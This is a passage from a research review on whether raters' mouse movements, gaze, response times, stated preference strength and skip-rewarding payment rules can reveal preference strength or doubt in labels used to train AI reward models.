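Much of the information in the mouse record came from scrolling. Long answers overflowed their boxes, so people had to keep the mouse inside a box to read the rest of its answer, and the mouse followed their eyes closely. With short answers, people could leave the mouse anywhere, so its position was only weakly related to where they looked, and the random forest relied more on gaze.

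People also tended to finish the answers they liked, so the furthest point they reached was a useful clue to their preference. How far a rater reads is a plausible sign of interest but an ambiguous sign of doubt, because a rater may read to the end to check something or stop halfway after spotting a mistake.

Some features covered the whole session, including the time workers spent entering their verdict or typing the next question, so part of the signal may come from after the decision. This is not a problem for inferring a preference, but data from after the decision is of little help in detecting hesitation before it.

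### Training on the predicted choices

Chang and colleagues next used the predicted choices to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training. Training on predictions from text raised the average score by 0.12, and training on predictions that used mouse records but not gaze raised it by 0.35, each with a margin of error of about 0.1.

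Better prediction did not reliably lead to better training. Adding gaze made the predictions slightly more accurate but cut the gain from 0.35 to 0.19. Chang and colleagues suspect the random forest fitted noise in the webcam data.

Training on the workers' actual choices gave a gain of only 0.11, less than training on the choices predicted from mouse data. But the comparison changed the training method as well as the labels. Each prediction came with a degree of confidence, and the method put more weight on the confident ones. The actual choices had no confidence figure, so the researchers used a different version of the method. The predictions' advantage may therefore come more from the confidence figures than from the mouse data.

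In a small human evaluation, workers searched the web to verify claims in one model's answers to 30 prompts. The model's overall rating rose significantly after training on the mouse and gaze predictions. Its rating for factual accuracy rose by 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Why predicting a choice can't show that it was mistaken

Suppose a rater reads a fluent but wrong answer about leap years to the end, glances at a curt but correct one, and picks the fluent one. A model trained to predict raters' choices would learn to predict this mistake. If it were perfectly accurate, it would reproduce every mistaken label, leaving no discrepancies between its predictions and the labels to investigate.

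A few of the labels that differ from a model's predictions may be slips. For example, a rater who spends a minute on answer A, barely looks at answer B and then selects B may have clicked the wrong button. But if a model correctly predicts 64% of choices, its predictions differ from 360 labels in every 1,000. Even if 50 of those 360 labels were slips and there were no others, the remaining 310 would be choices that the rater meant to make.

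The model's uncertainty might be more useful. If the model gives each answer about a 50% chance, the rater probably divided their attention evenly and may have been undecided. Chang and colleagues did not compare this uncertainty with how sure the workers felt or with the facts. Their material was also poorly suited to such a test, because they picked topics that people had heard of but didn't know well, and models whose mistakes would not be obvious to them.

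### Slower reading of rejected answers

In an eye-tracking study, *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 people as they read pairs of AI answers, one after the other. They spent more time per word on the rejected answers. The average difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, so the rejected answer took longer per word in roughly 58% of pairs. This suggests that people don't simply look longer at what they like, so a long look could still be a sign of doubt.

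The two findings are compatible, since a person can read more of an answer they like and still read each word faster. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used other people's labels from the original dataset, rather than their participants' own choices, to decide which answers counted as rejected. The slower reading could mean that participants sensed an answer's weakness, or only that worse answers are harder to read.

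Raters probably spent longer reading the rejected answers at least partly because of how those answers were worded. The researchers ran the answers through a program that estimates reading times from the text alone, and it also predicted longer times for the rejected answers, though the difference was smaller than the one measured in raters.

### Testing behaviour against correct labels

The studies of AI answers and images recorded similar behaviour but used it to predict different things. The last column of the table shows how each prediction would apply to a rater who picks the fluent wrong answer about leap years.

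| Study | What the researchers compared with behaviour | Strength | Effect on the leap-year label |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Agreement with another rater | AUC of about 0.54 for path length | Raises no alarm if most raters are persuaded |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | The rater's stated confidence | AUC of 0.70 | Raises an alarm only if the rater feels unsure |
| Chang and colleagues | The rater's choice | 64% correct | Supports the mistaken choice |
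| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Other people's preference | About 58% of pairs | Favours whichever answer is easier to read |

Predicting correctness requires labels that someone has checked. *LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used such labels from Project Sidewalk, in which volunteers look through street images and mark things that matter to people with mobility disabilities, such as kerb ramps and obstacles. The researchers wrote simple rules, based on volunteers' behaviour and on knowledge of streets, to estimate which of a large number of unchecked labels were wrong. They trained a model on those rough estimates, then refined it with expert-verified labels. With as few as 50 verified labels, the model beat standard methods trained on 20 times as many.

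The team then tested the system on 34 newcomers. Some of them got a prompt whenever the model flagged a likely mistake. Their accuracy was 19.2% higher than that of the group without prompts, and they worked just as fast. They said the prompts helped most when they were already unsure.

This shows that a system can learn to catch mistakes as people make them, at least when an expert can tell from a photograph whether the person was wrong. The model also used facts about streets, so the result doesn't show that behaviour alone would have been enough. For AI answers, an equivalent system would combine data on how a rater reads with an automatic check of the answer's claims, and most of its accuracy might come from the check.

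The PreferRead data are public, so a first test using only behaviour wouldn't need new raters. Experts could check the facts in the 1,000 pairs, then compare how people read when they chose the sounder answer and when they chose the worse one. If 500 of the roughly 3,000 judgements favoured the worse answer, there would be about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, the same size as the difference in path length. Many of the prompts are about matters of taste, like the flavouring of beef patties, so the number of clear factual mistakes may be well below 500.

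## Models that turn response time into strength of preference

Researchers can predict a rater's choice from mouse and gaze records without a theory of how people decide, but psychologists do have a theory for response time. It holds that people choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the two seem about equal. Response time could therefore show how strong a preference is, which the label leaves out. Since 2024, machine-learning researchers have used this theory to learn more from each preference label.

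### Evidence that builds up until it reaches a limit

The *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes a choice between two options, such as answers A and B:

1. The person starts with no evidence either way, so a running total stands at zero.
2. From moment to moment the total moves by a steady amount, the *drift* v, plus random noise. The drift is positive if the person prefers A and negative if they prefer B. Its size is the preference strength.
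3. The person picks A when the total reaches +a, or B when it reaches −a. The time this takes is the *decision time*.

The limit a represents caution. Cautious people wait for more evidence, so they take longer but pick the option they prefer more often. The noise explains why people sometimes pick the option they like less, and why the same pair can take them three seconds one day and one second the next.

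If the noise has a standard size, two formulas follow:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. For an exact tie (v = 0), the mean decision time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2av, so the drift-diffusion model predicts the same choice probabilities and also predicts decision times.

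To combine the two, count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. The mean choice is then P(A) − P(B), which works out as tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean decision time cancels the tanh terms:

mean choice / mean decision time = v/a

This result also has a more intuitive derivation. Noise averages out to zero, so the total at the end of a decision averages v times the mean decision time. The total always ends at +a or −a, so its average is also a times the mean choice. Setting these two expressions equal gives the same ratio.

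### Time helps most when choices are nearly unanimous

The table applies the formulas to three preferences for A, with a = 1 and time in seconds.

| Preference for A | Drift v | Share of choices for A | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.25 | 62% | 0.245 | 0.98 s | 0.25 |
| Strong | 2 | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.48 s | 2 |
| Very strong | 4 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.25 s | 4 |

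Choices easily distinguish the weak preference from the strong one but hardly distinguish the strong from the very strong, because A would get about 98 of 100 votes in one case and all 100 in the other. Decision time still falls by half between the strong and very strong preferences. If all 100 people choose A, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite best estimate of A's lead, but the ratio in the last column still gives a finite estimate.

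*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Shen Li, Yuyang Zhang and colleagues, 2024) brought this ratio into preference learning. Its algorithm chooses which pairs of options to ask a person about, and has a fixed amount of that person's time to find their favourite. One example in the paper is an online shop whose users skip almost every product. Their choices are nearly all the same, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

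The algorithm calculates the ratio for each pair it has asked about. It then fits a formula that scores every option from its features, so an answer about one pair also helps score other options.

To test the method, the researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person in three datasets of real food choices, with 42, 31 and 39 people, and used the fitted models to simulate new answers. Using decision times made the algorithm less likely to pick the wrong favourite in all three datasets. But since a drift-diffusion model produced every answer in the test, the result shows only that the method works on people who behave as the model assumes.

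### When each pair has only one label

The ratio is calculated from averages, but a typical preference dataset has only one label per pair. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) adapted the method to such data and to neural-network reward models. They use a simple version of the drift-diffusion model in which the drift is the difference between the two options' scores. They assume all raters share the same scores, and in the main analysis they treat the limit *a* as known.

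If a pair has no average response time, a developer can train a second model to predict one from similar pairs. The simplest method then looks for a score difference r that matches the choice when multiplied by the predicted time t. Any error in the predicted time directly distorts the score.

Sawarni and colleagues avoid most of this problem with a *Neyman-orthogonal loss*, a training objective designed so that small errors in such helper estimates nearly cancel out. It needs a rough first estimate of the score difference, r₀, which ordinary training on choices can provide. With T as the recorded decision time, training minimises the average of:

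(choice − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

The middle term makes the correction. For the strong preference in the table, the true score difference is 2. If the predicted time is 10% too long (0.53 seconds instead of 0.48) and the first estimate is 20% too high (2.4), the simple method gives 0.964 / 0.53 = 1.82, or 9% too low. Recorded times are on average 0.048 seconds shorter than predicted, so the middle term adds 0.048 × 2.4 = 0.116 to the mean choice. The corrected estimate is 1.08 / 0.53 = 2.04, or 2% too high. The remaining error is roughly the product of the two original errors.

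Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when scores are a weighted sum of features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true scores. Adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth, which is much slower. Their formulas imply that, for the very strong preference in the table, a developer using only choices would need about 186 times as many labels to estimate the drift as well as one who also used response times. The figure is about 7 for the strong preference and 1.04 for the weak one, so recording times would save almost no labels on pairs where raters are nearly undecided.

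All three experiments used simulated choices and response times. Two also used artificial options and true scores. The third used real prompts and AI-generated images from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset, but the researchers simulated the choices and times from "true" scores produced by PickScore, an existing image-scoring model. The new method estimated scores more accurately than both training on choices alone and the simple time-based method.

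Another experiment, with artificial scores and various values of a, tested whether more accurate scores led to better choices. At the highest value, 2.5, adding response times halved the mean squared error in the scores, from 20.2 with choices alone to 10.1. The average loss from picking the worse option fell by only 18%, and the simple time-based method did almost as well. Much of the improvement was in estimating how much better one option was than the other, which matters less if the developer mainly needs to know which is better.

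### Tests on people's own response times

Two later papers tested related methods on response times recorded from people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tried to estimate the average preference of a group whose members disagree and are anonymous. It used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. Its benchmark was the average of separate estimates for each person. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with that benchmark, the estimate from pooled choices levelled off at about 0.994, and the one that also used response times reached 0.998. Response times improved the estimate, but there was little room for improvement because choices alone already matched the benchmark closely.

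Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, found a larger benefit from response times. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, on real food choices from the same 42 people whose data Shen Li and colleagues had used. They then gave the model 16 choices by people it had not trained on and had it predict other choices. Its accuracy was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without them.

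| Paper | Choices and times from people | Simulated choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Shen Li and colleagues | Food choices, used only to fit the models | Every answer in the tests |
| Sawarni and colleagues | None | Every answer |
| Echenique and colleagues | Payments now or later | Separate tests with artificial preferences |
| Sun and colleagues | Food choices | Separate tests with artificial preferences |

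Choosing a snack or a payment is much simpler than comparing two AI answers. Unlike *ResponseRank* (2025), these four papers did not test real ratings of AI answers.

### A slow label loses weight but keeps its direction

The method of Echenique and colleagues multiplies each choice, +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on the decision time, and then averages the results. With a = 1, their formula gives a weight of 3.0 to a choice made in a quarter of a second, 0.16 to one made in a second, and 0.004 to one made in two seconds. The weight approaches zero but never becomes negative, so if a rater picks the wrong answer about leap years after a long hesitation, the method treats the two answers as nearly tied, with the wrong one still slightly ahead.

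Reducing a wrong label's weight can still be useful. In the leap-year example, a single wrong label put the fluent answer ahead in the reward model. If that label had had a sixth of the effect, the fluent answer would have scored 0.62 and the correct one 1.38, so the correct answer would have stayed ahead.

Weights can also change the result when several raters judge the same pair. Suppose two raters pick the wrong answer after one second each, and a third picks the right one in a quarter of a second. The weighted average favours the right answer over the majority's choice. But if two raters quickly approve a fluent mistake and the third hesitates before rejecting it, the weights strengthen the wrong majority. This is a realistic danger, because Brisson and colleagues found that people were quick to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

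With the loss of Sawarni and colleagues, however, a single record can pull the score difference below zero if the first estimate strongly favours an answer and the rater takes very long to choose it. This corrects an estimate that was too high. Over many labels for similar pairs, the score difference still ends up with the same sign as the mean choice if the model's assumptions hold.

In all these models, drift represents what the rater prefers, which may not be the correct answer. If a fluent mistake has persuaded the rater, the drift points towards the mistake. Response times would then help the reward model learn more precisely how persuasive the mistake was.

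In this model, decision time can't reveal when a rater slips and picks the option they like less. As Shen Li and colleagues note, choice and decision time are independent for any given pair, so slips take as long on average as other choices on the same pair. Slow choices include more slips only because more of them come from difficult pairs. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have the weak preference from the table and half the strong one. About 32% of the choices that take more than a second would be slips, compared with 16% of the quicker ones. But among the weak pairs alone, 38% of both slow and quick choices would be slips. A developer could use decision times to send difficult pairs to a second rater, but not to tell which labels on those pairs were wrong.

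More complex versions of the drift-diffusion model allow wrong choices to take longer than correct ones by letting the drift and the starting point vary between decisions. The simple ratio no longer holds exactly in those versions. Methods that use the ratio keep the mathematics manageable by ruling out a pattern that suppressed doubt might produce, in which a rater takes longer over a pair when choosing wrongly than when choosing correctly.

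### Slowness from reading, caution and distraction

One objection to these models is that long answers, slow reading and interruptions also lengthen response times, as does interest in an answer. Chang and colleagues found that measures of time were among the best clues to which answer a person preferred, because people tended to spend longer on the one they liked.

Researchers usually respond by dividing response time into decision time and *non-decision time*, which covers perceiving the options before weighing them. A developer can estimate the non-decision time and subtract it. Shen Li and colleagues treat it as constant for each person, and its average ranged from 0.37 to 0.75 seconds across their three sets of food choices. In their simulations, not subtracting it made little difference.

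Leaving it in would matter far more for AI answers. The raters in PreferRead took about a third of a second per word, so 200 words would take them about a minute. If a minute were added to every decision time in the table, the ratio for the very strong preference would be only 4% higher than for the strong one, when it should be twice as high. Subtracting an estimate of the reading time is also difficult. At the average level of caution in one of the food datasets, a tied choice would take about two seconds, but a 10% error in estimating a minute of reading would be six seconds.

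Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text, but argue that their method is only slightly sensitive to errors in it. Their claim that halving a small error should cut its effect to about a quarter seems too optimistic. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.1 seconds too little from every response time. The model that predicts times learns from the same records, so its predictions are also 0.1 seconds too long. The correction uses the difference between recorded and predicted times, where the extra 0.1 seconds cancels out, so it leaves the error in the predictions. For the strong preference, the estimated score difference would be 0.964 / 0.58 = 1.66 instead of 2, or 17% too low. With an error of 0.05 seconds it would be 9% too low, so halving the error only roughly halves its effect.

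Subtraction also assumes that people take in both options before they start to decide. This is plausible when they are choosing between two snacks, but raters probably start forming an opinion of an AI answer while they are still reading it, so reading and deciding overlap.

Differences in caution cause another problem, because the ratio measures v/a rather than v. In the food dataset with the widest range, a ran from 0.715 for the least cautious person to 2.467 for the most cautious. If both had the same preference, with a drift of 1, the less cautious person would decide in 0.44 seconds on average and pick the preferred option 81% of the time. The more cautious person would take 2.43 seconds and pick it 99% of the time. A developer who assumed equal caution would conclude that the less cautious person's preference was about three and a half times as strong, and would give less weight to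 the person whose choices were more reliable. Echenique and colleagues list varying caution among the limitations of their method. Estimating a separately for each rater would help, but it requires many labels from each identifiable rater. Their method is meant for anonymous data with as few as one label per person.

Distraction is harder to model because it follows no pattern. Shen Li and colleagues warn that online workers' attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable response times. For one of the food datasets, they discarded response times more than five standard deviations above the mean. This catches a rater who leaves for lunch, but probably not one who looks away for ten seconds. The model treats that ten-second delay as a sign of an almost perfect tie, so the label loses nearly all its weight even if the rater was sure and right.

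## ResponseRank and the test of response time on real ratings

Distraction and differences in caution do less harm if a method uses only the order of a rater's response times. A ten-second interruption can move a pair to the slowest place on a rater's list, but no further. *ResponseRank*, a paper that Timo Kaufmann and three colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, builds a training method on this idea. The researchers also tried the method on real ratings of AI answers, where response time didn't help.

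### From response times to a ranking

The method has four steps:

1. Put all the comparisons by one rater in a group. A group can also be narrower, such as one rater's comparisons of texts of similar length.
2. Write each comparison as a winner and a loser, and sort the group from the fastest choice to the slowest. The method treats a faster choice as a sign of a stronger preference.
3. Add an *anchor* at the bottom, an imaginary entry whose score is always 0.
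4. Train the reward model so that its score differences follow this order.

The score difference s is the winner's score minus the loser's. The fourth step uses the *Plackett–Luce model*, a formula for the probability of a ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of picks, with first place going to one of all the entries, second place to one of those left, and so on. At each pick, an entry's chance is:

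exp(s) / (sum of exp(s) over all entries not yet picked)

Multiplying these chances gives the probability of the whole ranking. The Plackett–Luce loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so reducing the loss makes the observed order more likely.

The paper illustrates this with four comparisons from one group. The last column applies the formula to the paper's example scores.

| Entry | Choice | Response time | Score difference s | Chance of being picked next |
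|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | A | 1.2 s | 1.7 | 41% |
| Comparison 2 | A | 1.7 s | 1.0 | 35% |
| Comparison 3 | B | 1.7 s | 0.9 | 48% |
| Comparison 4 | B | 2.3 s | 0.5 | 62% |
| Anchor | – | – | 0 | 100% |

The probability of this order is 4.3%, compared with 0.8% if all five entries had the same score. If the reward model got the first comparison backwards, with a difference of −1.7, the probability would fall to 0.2%. Comparisons 2 and 3 took equally long, so their order here is arbitrary. In the experiments on real ratings, the researchers split groups so that no ranking contained a tie.

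Because every comparison stands above the anchor, training pushes every winner's score above the loser's. The order of the comparisons adds information about how far above. If a group has only one comparison, the ranking contains just that comparison and the anchor, and its probability is:

exp(s) / (exp(s) + 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer can therefore include pairs with no recorded time by giving each one a group of its own.

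In ResponseRank, as in the methods based on drift-diffusion theory, a slow label still favors the answer the rater chose. In the leap-year example, ordinary training on the wrong label moved each answer's score by 0.73 points. Suppose ResponseRank instead ranks that label against one other comparison by the same rater, in which the winner already leads by a point. If the wrong label was the slower of the two, it moves the scores by 0.64 points, slightly less than in ordinary training. If it was the faster, it moves them by 0.91 points, which is more than in ordinary training. The wrong answer ends up ahead in both cases.

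### Tests on simulated raters

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on made-up options with known scores. Each trial had up to 50 training comparisons, divided among five simulated raters who worked at different speeds. In one of three versions, the raters always chose the better option and their response times perfectly reflected preference strength. In the other two, about 8% of choices were wrong and the times were noisy. One of these versions drew choices and times separately, and the other produced both from a drift-diffusion model.

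The table shows how often each method predicted the better option after training on all the data.

| Training method | No noise | Separate noise | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only (Bradley–Terry) | 77.7% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| ResponseRank | 82.1% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank, all raters in one pool | 73.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, times shuffled | 69.0% | 67.3% | 67.2% |

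ResponseRank performed as well as training on choices alone while using 61% to 83% as much data. The reduction was smallest in the drift-diffusion version, probably the most realistic of the three.

Shuffling the response times made ResponseRank perform much worse than ignoring them, because the reward model then had to fit differences in preference strength that didn't exist. Recording response times does no harm even if they turn out to be useless, since the harm comes from training on them.

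Pooling the raters also hurt performance. According to the main text, the pooled version stayed slightly above the choices-only baseline, but in the appendix figures it is 4 to 6 points below. When all the simulated raters worked at the same speed, pooling lowered performance by 2 points at most. The main simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of grouping by rater, because its speed differences were extreme. The slowest of the five raters would typically have been about ten times slower than the fastest.

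### The experiment on MultiPref

MultiPref is a public dataset in which 227 raters compared 10,461 pairs of AI answers to 5,323 prompts. Each pair has four ratings, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field. Raters chose the better answer overall and said whether their preference was clear or slight. They also compared the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons. The dataset records how long each rating took.

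To mimic a typical preference dataset, Kaufmann and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen rating from each four and left out ties. They built their reward models on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, and repeated each test 30 times with different training and test pairs. They compared three signals of preference strength:

- *Agreement* combined all four ratings, counting a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5. If three raters clearly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, agreement is (3 − 0.5) / 4, or 0.625.
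- *Stated strength* was the rater's own "clear" or "slight".
- *Response time* was the total time spent on a pair. The method compared it only between pairs of similar length that the same rater had judged.

As a control, they ranked comparisons in random order. The main test was RewardBench 2, a public reward-model benchmark whose questions came from outside MultiPref.

| Signal | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
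|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| Agreement | 55.6 | 80.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Random order | 47.7 | 76.3 |

Agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. Stated strength raised it by 0.6, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Response time lowered it by 5.4 points and did no better than a random order.

On held-out pairs from MultiPref, training with response times gave an accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 70.9% for ordinary training on choices alone. A random order gave 72.2%, so the gain came from the ranking loss, which seems to limit overfitting. Stopping the ordinary training a third earlier gave the highest accuracy, 74.2%.

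### What agreement and stated strength cost

The comparison favours agreement, because it uses four ratings per pair and the other signals use one. With agreement, the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the choices-only score on RewardBench 2. But each of those pairs needs four ratings, so the total number of ratings is about 2.8 times as high. Kaufmann and colleagues present agreement as a test of whether the method works with a good signal, and it does. When they used the same agreement scores to soften the labels in ordinary training, so that a divided pair might count as 70% for A, the gain was only 0.5 points and not significant.

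Stated strength was also at a disadvantage because it has only two values and "slight" was the more common. A third of the comparisons therefore could not be paired with one of the other strength and served as ordinary labels. The distinction still seems meaningful. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with low consistency among their slight preferences.

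### How weak the timing signal was

The appendix reports how the recorded times related to agreement and to the length of the texts.

| What the researchers correlated | Comparison made | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Time and text length | Within each rater | +0.47 |
| Time and agreement | Across all raters | −0.05 |
| Time and agreement | Within each rater | −0.08 |
| Time and agreement | Within each rater, texts of similar length | −0.05 |
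| Text length and agreement | Within each rater | −0.07 |

As expected, raters were quicker on pairs that people agreed about, but the effect is tiny. If the values roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.08 means that when a rater judges two pairs, the quicker one has the higher agreement about 53% of the time. Part of this effect comes from length, because longer texts took longer to judge and raters disagreed slightly more about them. Among texts of similar length, the figure is about 52%.

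Reading speed predicted disagreement about equally badly in PreferRead, the mouse-tracking dataset.

### Why response time failed

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's extra questions are the main problem. The recorded time covers the whole form, so it includes more than the time taken to choose. A rater who spots a glaring mistake might choose at once and then spend two minutes explaining it, which would make a strong preference look weak.

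The extra questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because simpler tasks have given similar results. Raters in PreferRead had little to do beyond choosing. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further options for unclear cases. The tweets were short and needed only one label each, but the students took almost exactly as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed on. The comparison is loose, because the researchers measured the time between one label and the next, which includes any breaks, and because judging the tone of a tweet is different from choosing between two answers.

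Careless raters could also explain why response time didn't help. If a method treats faster answers as stronger preferences, someone who clicks through without reading will be counted as having strong preferences. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked all raters' times together, they got worse results on MultiPref's own test pairs than with a random order, and they suggest that fast, careless raters may be one reason. The data probably does include some unreliable raters. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of all 227 raters and found that most were dependable, but a sizeable minority gave labels that deserved less weight. But comparing each rater's times only with their own other times should remove this problem, and response time still did no better than chance under that comparison.

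The remaining problem is that one person's carelessness can vary over time. The students who labelled tweets sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, and two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. Such a change would count as growing certainty under ResponseRank. Comparing times only within a single working session would reduce the problem. Even among these students, speed was a poor measure of quality, because agreement held steady when they first sped up and fell sharply only later.

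The signal may also be too small to detect amid the variation in reading time. Suppose decision time has a correlation of −0.6 with preference strength but varies by only about a second, while reading time varies by 20 seconds for unrelated reasons. The correlation between total time and preference strength would then be about −0.03. Grouping texts by length removes some of this variation, but a rater may study one 300-word answer and skim the next.

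Reading time seems the most likely main cause in MultiPref, with the extra questions adding to the noise. It can't explain the result for tweets, which take only seconds to read. In that case, agreement may be a poor measure of how sure people were. Most disputes were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and two people who set that boundary differently can both answer quickly and confidently.

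The same is true of AI answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) attributes most disagreements in MultiPref and a similar dataset to unclear requests and differing tastes in style. The weak correlations with agreement may therefore understate how well response time reflects one person's certainty. This doesn't change the benchmark result, which did not depend on agreement.

### Data that would separate the explanations

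Echenique and colleagues urge developers to record response times because doing so costs almost nothing. The MultiPref results suggest recording more than the total time. If the dataset had included the times when the answers appeared, when the rater chose between them and when the rater finished each further question, researchers could have tested the first explanation directly. A cleaner test would give half the raters the full form and ask the other half only to choose, using the same pairs for both groups.

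To test for carelessness, a developer could mix in pairs with an obvious right answer. If a rater's fastest labels on those pairs are often wrong, speed is a sign of inattention, not certainty. To test the effect of reading time, the developer could show raters short and long versions of the same answers. If response time tracked certainty with 30-word answers but not with 300-word ones, that would confirm that reading time was hiding the signal.

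These tests all concern preference strength. Finding out whether response time reveals missed errors would also require fact-checking the answers. An easier first step would be to look in MultiPref for raters who preferred one answer overall but marked the other as more truthful. Such raters would have noticed something that their overall label leaves out. If they also took longer than usual, response time would have some value as a signal of doubt, even though it failed as a measure of preference strength.

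### Agreement can't reveal an error that everyone missed

Agreement was the best of the three signals, but it can only expose an error that at least one rater avoided. If 80% of raters believe the fluent wrong answer about leap years, all four will choose it 41% of the time and the correct answer only 0.2% of the time. ResponseRank would rank a unanimous, clear preference for the wrong answer highest, so the error would do more damage than in ordinary training.

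Full agreement can also depend on who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. On 9.2% of them, the experts preferred one answer and the crowdworkers preferred the other. A developer who had hired only one group would have seen full agreement on those pairs and had no reason to check the labels.

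Many of these conflicts may be matters of taste, and the experts were not necessarily right, since the two experts on a pair gave different labels about half the time across the whole dataset. Experts and crowdworkers also disagreed about as often when one of the AI models was much better than the other as when the two were close, which fits poorly with the idea that agreement measures how much better one answer is. Having both groups rate each pair reveals such conflicts, but the 9.2% would not include an error that all four raters made.

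## Asking raters for their doubt directly

Raters can often just say when they are in doubt, which is more direct than inferring it from response times, mouse movements or gaze. Asking takes a few seconds per label, and the reply doesn't depend on the length of the answers being rated. However, the wording and timing of the question affect the reply, as does whether raters lose money by admitting doubt.

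### "Much better" and "slightly better"

The smallest change to a preference label is to let raters say how much better their chosen answer is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer used personal details about them. They could call either answer much better or slightly better, or the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them repeated some comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

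| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The remaining choices included switches to "about the same" as well as reversals. With so few repeats, the 15-point gap between the two strengths could be due to chance. Its margin of error runs from about −7 to +37 points.

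If the gap is real, "much better" carries considerably more information. Suppose each person leans towards one answer and follows that leaning with the same probability every time. People who agree with themselves 73.9% of the time must then follow their leaning 85% of the time, while those who agree with themselves 58.6% of the time must follow it 71% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those probabilities correspond to score leads of 1.7 and 0.9 points. The researchers took a cruder approach and built their reward model only on the 291 "much better" choices.

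Stated preference strength may have helped so little on MultiPref partly because it differs from certainty. A rater can be quite sure that one answer is slightly better, or can find the fluent leap-year answer much better written while doubting its accuracy. To record that doubt, the form would need a separate question about whether the answer is correct.

### Paying raters to skip

Raters who can't judge a pair could leave it blank, but many pay schemes discourage this. If a rater is paid for every completed question, a guess earns as much as a considered answer. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes skipping the most profitable choice when a rater is unsure.

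The employer hides some test questions with known answers among the real ones and chooses a threshold T, the confidence below which workers should skip. With G test questions, of which the worker gets C right and none wrong, the rule is:

payment = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^G × (1/T)^C

One wrong answer to a test question reduces the payment to the minimum. With T = 1/2, three test questions, a minimum of zero and a maximum of 80 cents, the payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer.

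Suppose a worker has answered two test questions correctly and is 40% sure of the third. Skipping it leaves the payment at 40 cents. Answering it gives a 40% chance of 80 cents and a 60% chance of nothing, which is worth 32 cents on average, so the worker should skip. A worker who was 60% sure would expect 48 cents and should answer. Because workers don't know which questions are tests, the same reasoning applies to every question.

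This version would not work for preference labels. A rater choosing between two options always thinks the one they favour is at least 50% likely to be right, so a threshold of one half never gives them a reason to skip. If the threshold T were 0.75, the payment would start at about 34 cents and rise by a third with each right answer, and a rater who was 60% sure would do better to skip.

Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule both rewards honest skipping and pays the minimum whenever every attempted test answer is wrong. A simpler rule could pay 27 cents for each right answer and 13 for each skip. That would also reward honesty, but someone who clicked at random on two-option questions would earn 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under the doubling rule. The doubling rule is harsh on honest workers, however, because someone who answers all three test questions, with a 90% chance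 of being right on each, would lose the whole bonus 27% of the time.

The researchers tried the rule on nine tasks on Amazon's crowdwork site, including labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers had the usual form and earned a fixed amount per right answer, 35 could skip questions, and 35 could also state how sure they were. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at similar or lower cost. Part of that drop is automatic, because skipping removes the hardest questions. For a fairer test, the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote on the five multiple-choice tasks, and skipping still lowered the error rate in most cases, often by half or more.

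The experiment changed the form and the payment together, so the option to skip may explain some of the effect credited to the payment rule. Shah and Zhou also doubt that workers fully understood the rule after a few minutes. A bigger problem for raters is that people who see AI advice almost stop saying "I don't know". Someone fully convinced by the fluent leap-year answer has no reason to skip under the rule.

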